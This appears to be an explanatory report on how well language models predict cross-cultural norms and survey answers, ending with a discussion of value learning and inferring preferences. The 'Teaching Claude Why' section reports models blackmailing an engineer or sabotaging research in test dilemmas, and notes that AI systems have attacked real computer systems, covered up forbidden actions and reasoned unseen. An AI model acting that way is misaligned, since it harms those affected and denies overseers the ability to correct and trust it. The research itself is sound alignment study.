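Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the 150 scenarios without naming any society. Three of the four models produced ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States a close second.

The models defaulted to their own picture of American norms, which wasn't especially accurate. When the researchers compared the models' answers with what people in the 90 societies had said, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest, depending on the model.

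Other studies find a similar but less regular tendency. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries on a set of broad cultural dimensions. With no country named, five of the models were closest to the United States. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 came close to Iran instead, and the models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were further from China than any of the other models. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors a model produced with and without a named culture. The model's default metaphors for death were closer to the American ones than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones. Its default metaphors for success were closer to the Japanese ones, and those for family showed no clear difference.

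Naming the country removes much, but not all, of the models' default toward the norms of English-speaking countries. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested three open models on documented norms from 75 countries. When the models answered freely and had no information about the country, their answers fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other 70. Information about people's values barely reduced the gap, but adding the country's name cut it to between 6 and 7 points. Someone in Lagos is therefore more likely than someone in Chicago to need to name their country to get advice that suits it.

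### Missing knowledge or the wrong question?

Training on the survey's results would have raised the cross-cultural correlations, so contamination can't explain why they are low. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, before the results appeared in a journal. The other three models came out in 2026, when the results had been available for months, yet two of them did slightly worse than GPT-5. If those two were trained on the results, they did not retain them in a useful form.

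Contamination is a more serious worry for the scenarios on which the models did well. Most of the scenarios come from a survey by Michele Gelfand and colleagues, published in 2011. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that this survey covered 180 combinations of behaviour and situation in 33 societies. It would be useful to compare the models' predictions with a rule that repeats the ratings from that survey.

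Eriksson and colleagues say their results can't settle whether the models lacked information about the societies or had it and failed to use it. The improvement with local languages suggests that English questions left some knowledge unused. *The Culture Within* also suggests this can happen, since its models could often pick the documented behaviour from a list but did not produce it when answering freely.

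Rewording the prompt made little difference, and the models still underestimated how much societies differ. The researchers tried asking directly how appropriate a behaviour was instead of what respondents would say, and tried a scale from 0 to 100. They also corrected a missing space in every prompt ("the appropriateness ofargue at a party"). In every version, the models had to answer with only a number. GPT-5 and Gemini produced a few hundred tokens of hidden reasoning before answering, and GPT-5.4 produced none. The researchers did not have a model spend an hour comparing Algeria with its neighbours before answering, and a model that did so might make much better use of what it knows.

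A model may also have plenty of the wrong kind of information. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) points out that naming a country can move a model's answers either towards the attitudes people there hold or towards what others say about those people, which can be quite different. Earlier research on national character found that people agree about what a given nation is like, but their descriptions don't match the average personality of its members. If the training text is full of such descriptions, more of it would make a model more confident but not more accurate.

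The four models are no longer the best available. The study did not test newer ones such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 90-society test since. The closest recent evidence is *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.8 placed 40 countries on two broad cultural dimensions. Its compression ratios were 0.65 and 0.89, much nearer to 1 than in the study of everyday norms. The newer model may explain the difference, but the task was probably also easier, because researchers have published rankings of countries on such dimensions for decades.

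### A theory with one number per society

If differences in everyday norms were mostly accidental, no predictor could do much better than these models without being told the answers. The 90-society survey team thinks the differences are fairly systematic. In their theory, people everywhere have similar concerns about a behaviour but weigh them differently. Societies with a more individualistic morality care more about protecting individuals from harm and leaving them free, and less about loyalty, authority and purity.

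To measure this, the survey included nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. The theory predicts that societies with high scores will be more permissive overall, because they value freedom, and especially tolerant of vulgar behaviour, because they care less about purity. But they should be relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour, such as laughing loudly in a library.

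The ratings matched all of these predictions. Across 71 societies, the score alone explained 57 percent of the variance in overall permissiveness. Each point on the scale was associated with ratings about 0.28 higher, so the predicted rating for Sweden is roughly 0.9 above Ethiopia's. By the same formula as before, a correlation of about 0.75 means the score would order 77 percent of pairs of societies correctly. The main results also held after adjusting for national income and for similarities between societies that are close in geography or language, so Galton's problem doesn't seem to explain them.

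This theory is useful for prediction because it requires little information about each society. People in more and less individualistic societies agreed closely about which scenarios are vulgar (a correlation of 0.96), inconsiderate (0.92) or senseless (0.88). An observer could therefore ask Swedes what is objectionable about singing on a bus, find out how Zambians weigh loyalty against harm, and estimate what Zambians think of singing on a bus without being told.

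In *Same flavours, different taste buds*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into the Moral Flavours Model. It predicts norms from how much concern a behaviour arouses, the type of concern, and how sensitive each society is to each type. They report that it predicts 88 percent of the variance in the 150 norms across the 90 societies, and 76 percent for 19 contested moral issues, such as euthanasia, across 42 societies.

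The theory's 88 percent and GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation of 0.27 measure different things, so they don't show that the theory is far better. The 88 percent includes the differences between behaviours, which GPT-5 also predicted well. Even the 57 percent is for a society's average over all the scenarios, which is easier to predict than its view of a single one. The theory also had an advantage because its scores for individualistic morality came from the same people whose norms were being predicted, while the language models got only the name of the country. A fairer comparison would give a model those scores too, or have it estimate them from text, and then test both the model and the theory on one scenario at a time.

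The theory predicted change less well. For 12 of the behaviours, the researchers compared the new ratings with ones Gelfand's team collected between 2000 and 2003. They expected the world to have become more individualistic and therefore more tolerant of vulgar behaviour. Norms did become slightly more permissive overall, and crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies in the main comparison. But norms about vulgar behaviour became stricter, and flirting in particular became less acceptable. The researchers suggest that people now see public vulgarity as inconsiderate to bystanders, which may be right, but they thought of this explanation only after seeing the result.

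The language models were also mostly poor at estimating how norms had changed. Eriksson and colleagues asked each model to estimate the ratings people would have given twenty years earlier, and compared the implied changes with the measured ones. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction right in 46 to 52 percent of scenarios, while always guessing that a norm had loosened would have been right in 56 percent. GPT-5 and Claude's estimates correlated weakly with the size of the changes, but the correlation disappeared when the researchers left out listening to music on headphones, which had become much more acceptable and has been written about a great deal. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the simple guess, at 65 percent, and its estimates still had a moderate correlation of 0.35 without the headphones scenario.

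## Predicting values surveys in countries and on questions held out of training

In the 90-society study, the models had only the name of a country and what they had learned in pretraining. Researchers can give a model more information by training it on survey answers from some countries before asking it about others, or by showing it some of a country's answers and asking it to predict the rest.

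Most of these studies use the World Values Survey, which covers family, religion, work, trust, politics and contested acts such as divorce. In the 2017–2022 wave, more than 80,000 people in 66 countries answered over 250 questions. The survey measures broad values more than tastes, and has no questions about liquorice or chili. But its samples represent whole countries far better than the mostly student samples in the study of everyday norms.

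Early studies put the survey's questions directly to a model. *Which Humans?* (Mohammad Atari and colleagues, 2023) reported that the GPT models of the time answered most like people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in the languages of the countries surveyed. Its answers varied with the language but still fitted English-speaking and Western European countries best. Both studies measured a model's default answers rather than its predictions about a named country.

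### Training on 46 countries

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to predict how a country's answers to a survey question divide among the options. For example, one prompt asks how someone from Andorra would answer a question about their interest in politics, and lists four options, from A for "very interested" to D for "not at all interested". The predicted shares are the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters, rescaled to add up to 100 percent. The real shares were 15, 29, 28 and 28 percent.

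During training, the penalty for a wrong prediction is

penalty = sum over the options of real share × log(real share ÷ predicted share)

This is zero if the predicted shares are exactly right, and large if the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose. Cao and colleagues adjusted the models to reduce it over 6,841 question-country pairs.

Those combinations came from 46 countries and 150 questions on subjects such as trust, migration and the economy. The researchers held out 61 questions about politics, eight African countries, and 11 countries with a medium-sized GDP, such as Peru, Czechia and New Zealand. This let them test the models on familiar questions in new countries, new questions in familiar countries, and new questions in new countries.

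Countries held out of fine-tuning still appear in the pretraining text, and the fine-tuning data may cover their neighbours. The fine-tuning data included Bolivia and Ecuador, which border Peru, as well as Slovakia and Australia, whose people probably answer somewhat like Czechs and New Zealanders. It included no African countries, but it did include Jordan, whose answers may be a reasonable guide to Egypt's.

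### Naming the wrong country

Cao and colleagues scored the predictions as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the real and predicted shares with the average of the two. The score is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if they have no answer in common.

A fine-tuned model could get a high similarity by learning only the shared pattern, so the researchers repeated the tests with the country in each prompt replaced by a random one. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024.

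| | Familiar questions, African countries | New questions, familiar countries |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, right country | 0.650 | 0.585 |
| After fine-tuning, random country | 0.826 | 0.756 |
| After fine-tuning, right country | 0.881 | 0.777 |

For this Llama model, naming the right country instead of a random one added about 0.05 on familiar questions and 0.02 on new ones. The average gains across all seven models in the study were about 0.04 and 0.02. Most of the Llama model's improvement from fine-tuning did not depend on naming the right country, since about three-quarters of the improvement on familiar questions and nine-tenths on new ones remained when the prompt named the wrong one.

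Even these small gains probably exaggerate the models' knowledge of particular countries. If a prompt names the Netherlands but the prediction is compared with Egyptian answers, a model that responds to country names will shift its prediction away from those answers and do worse than if it had ignored the name. A comparison with a single prediction for all countries would be fairer. Under the squared-error formula used for the 90 societies, an optimally cautious predictor gains only half as much over a single prediction as over its own predictions with the countries shuffled. Cao and colleagues' similarity is not a squared error, so the factor of one half is only a rough guide here.

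The researchers also tried changing the order of the answer options. This lowered the similarity for familiar questions in Africa from 0.881 to 0.820, a slightly larger drop than naming a random country caused. As they point out, the effect is small compared with the benefit of fine-tuning, but it is large compared with the benefit of knowing the country.

The country's name did carry some information, and it seems to in Europe as well. In tests on the European Social Survey, *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* found that giving the model the wrong country name lowered accuracy, and that the model predicted the order of countries better than the distances between them. Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models also understated the differences between countries.

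All seven models tested were open, dated from 2023 to early 2025, and had at most 32 billion parameters. Size made little difference. After fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter model had an average similarity of 0.822, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama had 0.823.

### Would copying another country do as well?

A model should also have to beat a rule that copies answers from neighbouring countries. Cao and colleagues test a somewhat similar rule in their appendix. It uses BERT, an older language model, to find the training question and country whose wording is most similar to the one in the test, then copies the answers. Its answers had an average similarity of 0.439, compared with 0.823 for the fine-tuned Llama.

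However, this rule looks for similar text, not for countries that are near each other or share a history. Another simple rule in the same table predicts the average answers of the 46 training countries whenever the question is familiar, and its score of about 0.51 on familiar questions is oddly low. The fine-tuned Llama scored 0.826 on such questions with random country names, when it could hardly have known more than the average, so the average itself should have scored about as well. Perhaps the researchers calculated the scores for the simple rules differently, but the reported figures are hard to believe. It remains an open question whether fine-tuning predicts Egypt's answers better than copying Jordan's would.

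Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, used a country's known answers without fine-tuning a model. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025, answer the survey as up to 300 varied characters. They then used a regression to weight the characters so that their combined answers matched the country's real answers on some questions as closely as possible, and used the same weights to predict the rest. With fewer than 200 known answers for each place, the similarity on political questions was between 0.71 and 0.75 for the United States, Britain and Hong Kong, compared with 0.78 for Cao and colleagues' method.

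For Hong Kong, they tried the method with characters invented for Hong Kong and then with characters invented for the United States, fitting the weights to Hong Kong's answers both times. The American characters gave better predictions overall. The researchers think this is because the American characters were more varied, which gave the regression more information. The similarity between the two places also matters. The shares of Americans and Hong Kong residents who chose each answer correlated at 0.85, so most of what there was to predict was common to both. On questions where the two places differed most, the Hong Kong characters gave the better predictions more often.

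### The commonest answer

Predicting one person's answer is harder than predicting the share of a country's people who choose each answer, because people in the same country disagree. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested this on 10,000 respondent-question pairs from 12 countries in the World Values Survey. The model got a description of each respondent, about 60 words long, that covered age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and community activity. The description also placed the person on two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the survey, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The model then had to give that person's answer as a single number.

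Ziaei fine-tuned some of the models on 15 of the survey's questions and tested all of them on six others, such as how important family is and whether homosexuality can be justified. The table shows how often several models and two simple rules gave exactly the right answer.

| Predictor | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.0% |
| Always the question's commonest answer | 52.6% |
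| GPT-4o | 52.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B, fine-tuned on the survey | 57.9% |
| Always the commonest answer in the person's country | 63.2% |

GPT-4o, released in 2024, did as well as a rule that ignored both the person and the country. GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from 2026, did no better than the rule. The best fine-tuned model beat the rule by about five points. It was a version of Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024.

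The rule in the last row has an unfair advantage because Ziaei worked out each country's most common answers from the same people the rule was tested on. But there were about 140 people for each question and country, so this should raise its score only slightly. Predicting that a Kenyan would give the most common Kenyan answer therefore worked better than having Tulu 3 predict from that person's age, religion and values.

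All of these percentages are uncertain because they are based on only six questions. Two of the six also helped determine where a person fell on the two scales, so the descriptions partly revealed the answers to those questions. Without them, the fine-tuned model's lead over GPT-4o falls from 5.1 points to 2.8.

### Disagreement among Nigerians

Ziaei also measured dispersion retention, the ratio of the predicted to the real standard deviation of answers within a country. The fine-tuned Tulu model kept half of the real spread on average. It kept 70 to 87 percent for the five Western countries, 16 percent for Ethiopia, and 11 percent for Nigeria.

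Losing the disagreement within a country differs from compression, which concerns the differences between countries. Suppose half of all Kenyans answer 1 on a question and the other half answer 9, while every Dane answers 7. A model that predicts 5 for every Kenyan and 7 for every Dane gets the gap between the national averages exactly right but loses all the disagreement among Kenyans. A model that predicts the same wide mixture of answers for both countries would keep plenty of disagreement among Kenyans but show no difference between Kenya and Denmark.

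Some loss of spread is reasonable because a 60-word description can't explain all the differences between people. Ziaei estimates that giving the expected answer for each description would keep about 31 percent of the real spread. Tulu kept much more for Western countries and much less for Nigeria and Ethiopia, so Ziaei concludes that the model discarded differences that the descriptions supported.

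That may be right, but the benchmark does not quite fit the test, because counting exact matches rewards predicting the most likely answer rather than the average one. If 60 percent of young Nigerians and 80 percent of old ones answer 1, the best guess is 1 for everybody. A predictor could have learned this age difference and still show no spread in its answers.

The clearest example is a question about whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Tulu answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries where the question was asked, and GPT-4o's answers didn't vary either. Both were right 79 percent of the time. But the average answer in Kenya was 3.44, so many Kenyans must have chosen much higher numbers. A ministry that used the simulation to plan a campaign against domestic violence would wrongly conclude that everyone already believes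 wife-beating is never justified.

GPT-4o could predict that people disagree about this when it was asked for probabilities. In a smaller test, Ziaei asked it how likely each answer was for a given description, then drew an answer at random using those probabilities. The spread of answers to this question then almost exactly matched the real one. Over all six questions, the share of exact matches fell from 51 to 40 percent, but that isn't necessarily a fault, because always giving the majority's answer produces more matches, as in the example of the life stories. On the importance of family, however, the method produced twice the real spread.

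Post-training seems to be part of the cause. Before post-training, Llama 3.1 70B's answers varied somewhat too much for Western and other countries alike, with a dispersion retention of 1.22. After the first stage of post-training, retention was 0.81 for Western countries and 0.43 for the others, while accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. This fits the suspicion that post-training also distorted the simulated music listeners. But some of the original variety may have been noise, and the gap between Western and other countries barely appeared in Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model from another family.

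Making the fine-tuned models choose their answers more randomly didn't restore the spread. Replacing 5 percent of Tulu's answers with Qwen's raised the figure for Nigeria from 13 to 36 percent on the respondents used for that test. Qwen was much less accurate, so this may have added the right amount of disagreement without correctly predicting who disagreed.

### Patience, risk and trust

*The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2015) presents the Global Preference Survey, which measures willingness to take risks, patience, altruism, trust, and how readily people return favours and punish unfair treatment. It covers 80,000 people in 76 countries. To measure patience, for example, interviewers ask people to choose between some money today and a different amount in a year. These preferences vary more among people within a country than between countries.

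*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* simulates the survey for about 70,000 of the same people in 74 countries. Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered as each person. They were told the person's age, sex, region and country, and how good the person thought they were at maths. In nearly every case the questions were in the local language, so English can't explain the errors.

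The simulated answers were modestly related to the real ones. They matched the survey in 77 percent of comparisons between men and women or between young and old people. When the researchers instead divided the countries into two groups by a cultural measure, such as how traditional they were, the simulated answers matched the survey only half of the time.

The models did especially badly at predicting national averages. Averages should be easier to predict than individuals, because individual quirks mostly cancel out. Noise in the survey can't explain the poor predictions, since two random halves of each country's sample give almost the same averages. A more likely explanation is that the models had learned that older people tend to take fewer risks, which holds in many countries, but not how patient Swedes are compared with Peruvians.

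The models' predictions matched survey answers better in richer countries with better digital infrastructure, but the match did not depend on a country's population or its number of internet users. This suggests that the models don't simply do better where more people write online.

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere*, found that models similarly understated national differences in life satisfaction, which is a measure of well-being more than preference. The researchers gave four models descriptions of 64,000 people in 64 countries, including their income, health and country. After adjusting for circumstances such as income and health, the real differences from the United States ranged from 2.1 points lower to 1.0 point higher on a ten-point scale. In the models' predictions, these differences were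 mostly within half a point.

The models failed to predict the high satisfaction of Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians, although researchers had reported it in Latin America for years. So the error probably wasn't due to a lack of information in their training data. An ordinary regression fitted to other people's answers in the same survey was off by 1.37 points on average, compared with 1.57 to 1.80 for the language models. The four models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were mostly small ones from 2024 and early 2025.

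### Profiles built from people's own answers

If a country's name is not enough for a model to predict how people there answer, researchers can add what some of those people value to the prompt. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. They took World Values Survey respondents' answers to the ten questions that Inglehart and Welzel used for their two scales, and turned each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". Given one respondent's ten sentences, a language model predicted that person's answer to a different question. Averaging the predictions over a sample of Ghanaians, for example, gave a prediction for Ghana.

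A sentence that just stated that the person opposed homosexuality might lead a model to predict conservative views on everything. Sentences written to discourage such generalizations gave better predictions.

The test covered 35 other questions in ten countries, most of which lie at the extremes of the two scales. The models were current in spring 2026 and included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and several open models. For most pairs of model and country, the value profiles gave smaller errors than either naming the country or describing people by age, sex and education. The gains were largest for countries that the other methods predicted badly, such as Ghana, and this narrowed the gap with countries such as Britain.

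Adding the person's nationality to a value profile made only a modest difference. Larger models tended to predict better than smaller ones when they had a profile, but not when they had only the name of a country. Apparently the larger models were better at drawing conclusions from evidence about people, but lacked additional useful information about countries such as Ghana, or at least did not use it.

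The profiles did not fully restore the disagreement within countries, so Abels and colleagues added a correction:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/*T*) × e^(*β* × answer)

If *T* is above 1, the first factor makes the answers' probabilities more equal, which usually increases the spread. That alone would pull the average towards the middle of the scale, so the researchers choose *β* to keep the average where it was. They set *T* using the real answers to all the other questions, and the corrected spread came close to the human one. The correction helps a user who needs to know how much people disagree, but it can't be used to identify which people hold which view.

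The European study found that more detailed profiles of people did not consistently improve predictions once the model was given their country. One possible reason is that models have already learned a relatively large amount about European countries. Abels and colleagues also found smaller improvements for countries that models already predicted well. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which covers 59 countries and 161 questions, ranked the countries by how accurately each model predicted them. Leaving out any one topic hardly changed the rankings, so which countries a model predicts well does not seem to depend on any single subject.

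### How much does a value profile give away?

Some of the test questions are close to those used for the value profiles. One of Inglehart and Welzel's questions is how important God is in a person's life, and one of the test questions is how important religion is, so predicting the second answer from the first takes hardly any inference. But the test also includes confidence in the police, government ownership of business and whether the army should rule, which are much less closely related to the profile. The profiles improved predictions for most of the questions, so near-repeats can't account for all of the gain.

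This is similar to predicting that Finns like salty liquorice from their liking for rye bread and pine tar. Abels and colleagues tested whether models can infer some of a society's values from others, which is a useful ability. They did not test whether the models could have predicted the ten answers in the profile. The models may also have seen the other answers in training, since the survey's results have been public for years.

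The comparison also leaves out an ordinary regression. A statistician could use data from other countries to estimate how the ten answers relate to confidence in the police, then apply the result to Ghana. In the study of life satisfaction, regressions beat the language models, although the regressions had the advantage of being fitted to data from people in the same countries. Without a regression for comparison, it is unclear how much the language model adds beyond what the correlations in the survey could already predict.

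The method also requires a survey of Ghanaians, and whoever runs that survey can usually just add the question they want answered. The method would be most useful when a question comes up after the survey is over. Wang and colleagues tested a case of this kind with their weighted characters. They hid some of the answers from the World Values Survey's previous wave and estimated them from the newer wave and from other questions that appeared in both. With 72 such questions to learn from, their squared error on the test questions was 12 percent lower than if they had assumed that nobody's views had changed.

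## What the results mean for value learning

A developer who wants an AI system to act on people's values will need answers that no survey has collected. Language models can predict some of these answers, though they are much better at predicting what societies share than how societies differ. Whether their predictions are good enough depends partly on why people thought an AI would have to learn values.

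### Boredom and liquorice

The usual reason for having an AI learn human values is that nobody could write all of them down. Yudkowsky set out this view in *Value is Fragile* (2009). A powerful AI with almost every human value but no sense of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. An AI that valued the feeling of having helped a friend, but didn't care whether anyone had actually done so, could fill the future with that feeling alone. Yudkowsky concluded that leaving out one value can make the future worthless, though not every omission would.

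The argument is that values are complex and fragile: a full description of them would be very long, and a small omission can spoil everything when a powerful system pursues the rest. In a later paper on complex value systems (2011), Yudkowsky argued against the simple designs that people tend to suggest when they first hear about the problem.

Culturally contingent preferences add to the complexity of human values. A full table of the 90-society survey's results would need about 13,500 averages. A shorter description could use 150 numbers for the pattern the societies share, plus one score per society for individualistic morality. But it would get many details wrong, and the survey covers only a tiny part of what people care about.

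Most culturally contingent preferences have less to do with the fragility of value. An AI that ignored the Finnish taste for salty liquorice would make some Finns slightly worse off. Ignoring people's wish to choose their own food would do far more harm, but that wish is not specific to Finland. Boredom also seems to occur in every society, though Yudkowsky considers it an accident of evolution that other minds need not share. In that sense it is contingent, like the taste for ice cream, which the aliens failed to foresee. One exception among cultural preferences is the taboo on pork, since a system that ran a country's food supply and ignored it could seriously harm observant Jews and Muslims.

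### Does GPT-4 have the answers?

In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models had weakened part of the case for pessimism about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. He was writing about Yudkowsky, Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long warned that alignment would be very hard.

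A system might understand human values and still be no use to its developers, because it could lie about those values or stay silent. Barnett was interested in what he called value identification, which gives developers a function they can consult to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person would. Getting the system to pursue the outcomes that the function rates highly is a further problem.

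Barnett said that MIRI had expected it to be hard to get an AI to identify human values, as well as to make it care about them. He did not say that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, he illustrated the problem with the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, because the order left out everything else Mickey wanted. GPT-4 usually does what its user means, and anyone can ask it whether flooding the room would be bad. Barnett concluded that the complexity of value shows only that AI systems must learn values from data, which is weak evidence about how hard alignment is.

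Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He thinks it is hard to get anything at all into an AI's preferences, and that complexity matters because complicated things are even harder to get in. He had made much the same argument in his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes to a genie for her to be further from its centre, but forgets to wish for her to be unhurt. In 2024, he added a note saying that the essay was about what an AI has to value, not what it can predict.

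Barnett rightly protested that this answered a claim he had never made. Another commenter made the better objection that developers could also get moral advice by dialling a random phone number, which nobody thinks would make a superintelligence safe. Others answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the system and check every step. That is an advantage, but someone still has to build the system so that it follows the advice.

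The commenters also disagreed about whether "caring" means anything testable. One asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them itself. Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, accepted that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought the difficulty had always been making powerful systems care robustly, so that they still care after running for a long time or under much greater pressure to achieve a goal. Researchers can test this at least partly by changing the situation and seeing whether the model still behaves well.

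### Ordinary people, but where?

GPT-4's common sense mostly concerns values that people share everywhere, such as the view that the genie shouldn't throw the mother out of a window. Barnett's standard, the judgment of an ordinary person, is harder to apply where ordinary people in different countries disagree. The results on everyday norms support his claim much more strongly for shared values than for culturally contingent ones.

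This may not matter much to his dispute with MIRI. Keeping the broom from flooding the room requires only values that nearly everyone shares, and Yudkowsky has written that he would settle for an AI that doesn't kill everyone. Neither goal requires predicting culturally contingent preferences, such as whether Poles mind singing on buses. Those preferences matter more for a system that avoids catastrophe and then has to run a hospital in Lagos or plan school meals in Jakarta.

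The prediction results don't show whether a system would care about the preferences it predicts. On the benchmark of taboos, GPT-4o-mini often recognised a taboo when asked about it, then helped the user break it. The model may have failed to connect the request with the taboo, which would be more like forgetfulness than indifference, but the result would be the same for a Chinese colleague given a green hat.

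### Teaching the reasons

Recent training experiments bear more directly on caring. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed older models from the AI company Anthropic in fictional dilemmas where bad conduct, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research, would serve the model's assigned goal. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22 percent of the tests.

The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the misbehaviour rate only to 15 percent. When the training examples also included good ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent. But training on dilemmas so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate, broader audits.

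In another set of training examples, quite different from the test, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice in line with the constitution, where Anthropic explains the values it wants Claude to have and why. Three million tokens of this advice worked about as well on the test as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered, since the rate of bad behaviour rose to 19 percent when the team skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

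Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment. But afterwards the models answered differently when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe. A model can apparently learn Claude's intended values the way it learns that Finns like liquorice, without fully adopting them.

Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Some newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down,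 which makes it harder to tell why they acted.

These findings are compatible, because the large improvements came on particular tests of older models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. The findings suggest that training can make a model act on values to some extent, and in situations beyond the training examples if the training includes the reasons, but not reliably. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger similarly considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

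The same kind of experiment would work for taboos. Researchers could train two versions of a model to be careful about Chinese and Saudi taboos, including reasons in the training for only one. They could then check whether each version avoids breaking Ethiopian taboos that it already recognises when asked.

### Refusing pork in private

Even a system that reliably served people's preferences once it had learned them would first have to infer them from evidence, much of which is people's behavior. Inferring preferences from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it has a fundamental limit.

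A woman who always refuses pork in a village where pork is taboo might value the rule, or she might fear what the neighbours would do if she broke it. An observer could offer her pork in private to find out, but either response would have more than one explanation.

| In private, she | If she acts sensibly on what she wants | If she makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| eats the pork | She doesn't value the rule and feared the neighbours | She values the rule but gave in to temptation |
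| refuses the pork | She values the rule | She would like some, but overestimates the risk that the neighbours will find out |

The observer can't choose between the columns without assuming something about how rational the person is. More observations don't necessarily help, because each new action also has both kinds of explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the problem remains even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

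In their notation, a reward function *R* scores every action in every situation according to what the person wants. A planner *p* turns *R* into behaviour, and includes all of the person's skill, bias and error. The resulting behaviour, called a policy, is π:

*p*(*R*) = π

The observer knows only the agent's policy, π. For any reward function, some planner would produce π, even if that planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any set of preferences.

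It doesn't even distinguish a preference from its opposite. Suppose refusing pork scores 1, eating it scores 0, and the woman picks the action with the higher score. She refuses. Now suppose refusing scores −1, eating still scores 0, and she always picks the action with the lower score. She refuses again. If −*p* is the planner that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative, then

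(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

The woman's behaviour is therefore equally consistent with her wanting the opposite of everything she seems to want and always failing to get it.

Nobody would believe this, and the natural response is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann define an explanation's simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. By that measure, the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, since it only adds minus signs. An explanation on which she wants nothing and happens to behave this way is probably simpler than either, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation has to specify exactly how strong each of her biases is and where it applies.

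They argue for that last point but do not prove it. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. But the main conclusion seems secure. To learn what people want, a system needs assumptions about what counts as rational or which preferences are plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a system can't get them from behaviour alone. Without them, its loss could be at least half of the worst possible, whatever it does.

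This limits what better prediction can achieve. A model that perfectly predicted who eats pork in every culture would still be unable to identify who values the taboo. The assumptions needed to work that out may also be culturally contingent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and basic ideas about rationality also vary between cultures. An engineer in California might assume that the woman fears her neighbours, while her neighbours might assume that she is devout.

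### What people write about themselves

People also explain their behaviour in writing. The woman might write to a cousin that she finds the rule absurd but that her mother-in-law would never forgive her for breaking it. Novels describe characters who eat bacon in secret and feel ashamed afterwards. A language model learns from a great deal of such writing, whereas the observer in the theorem sees only behaviour.

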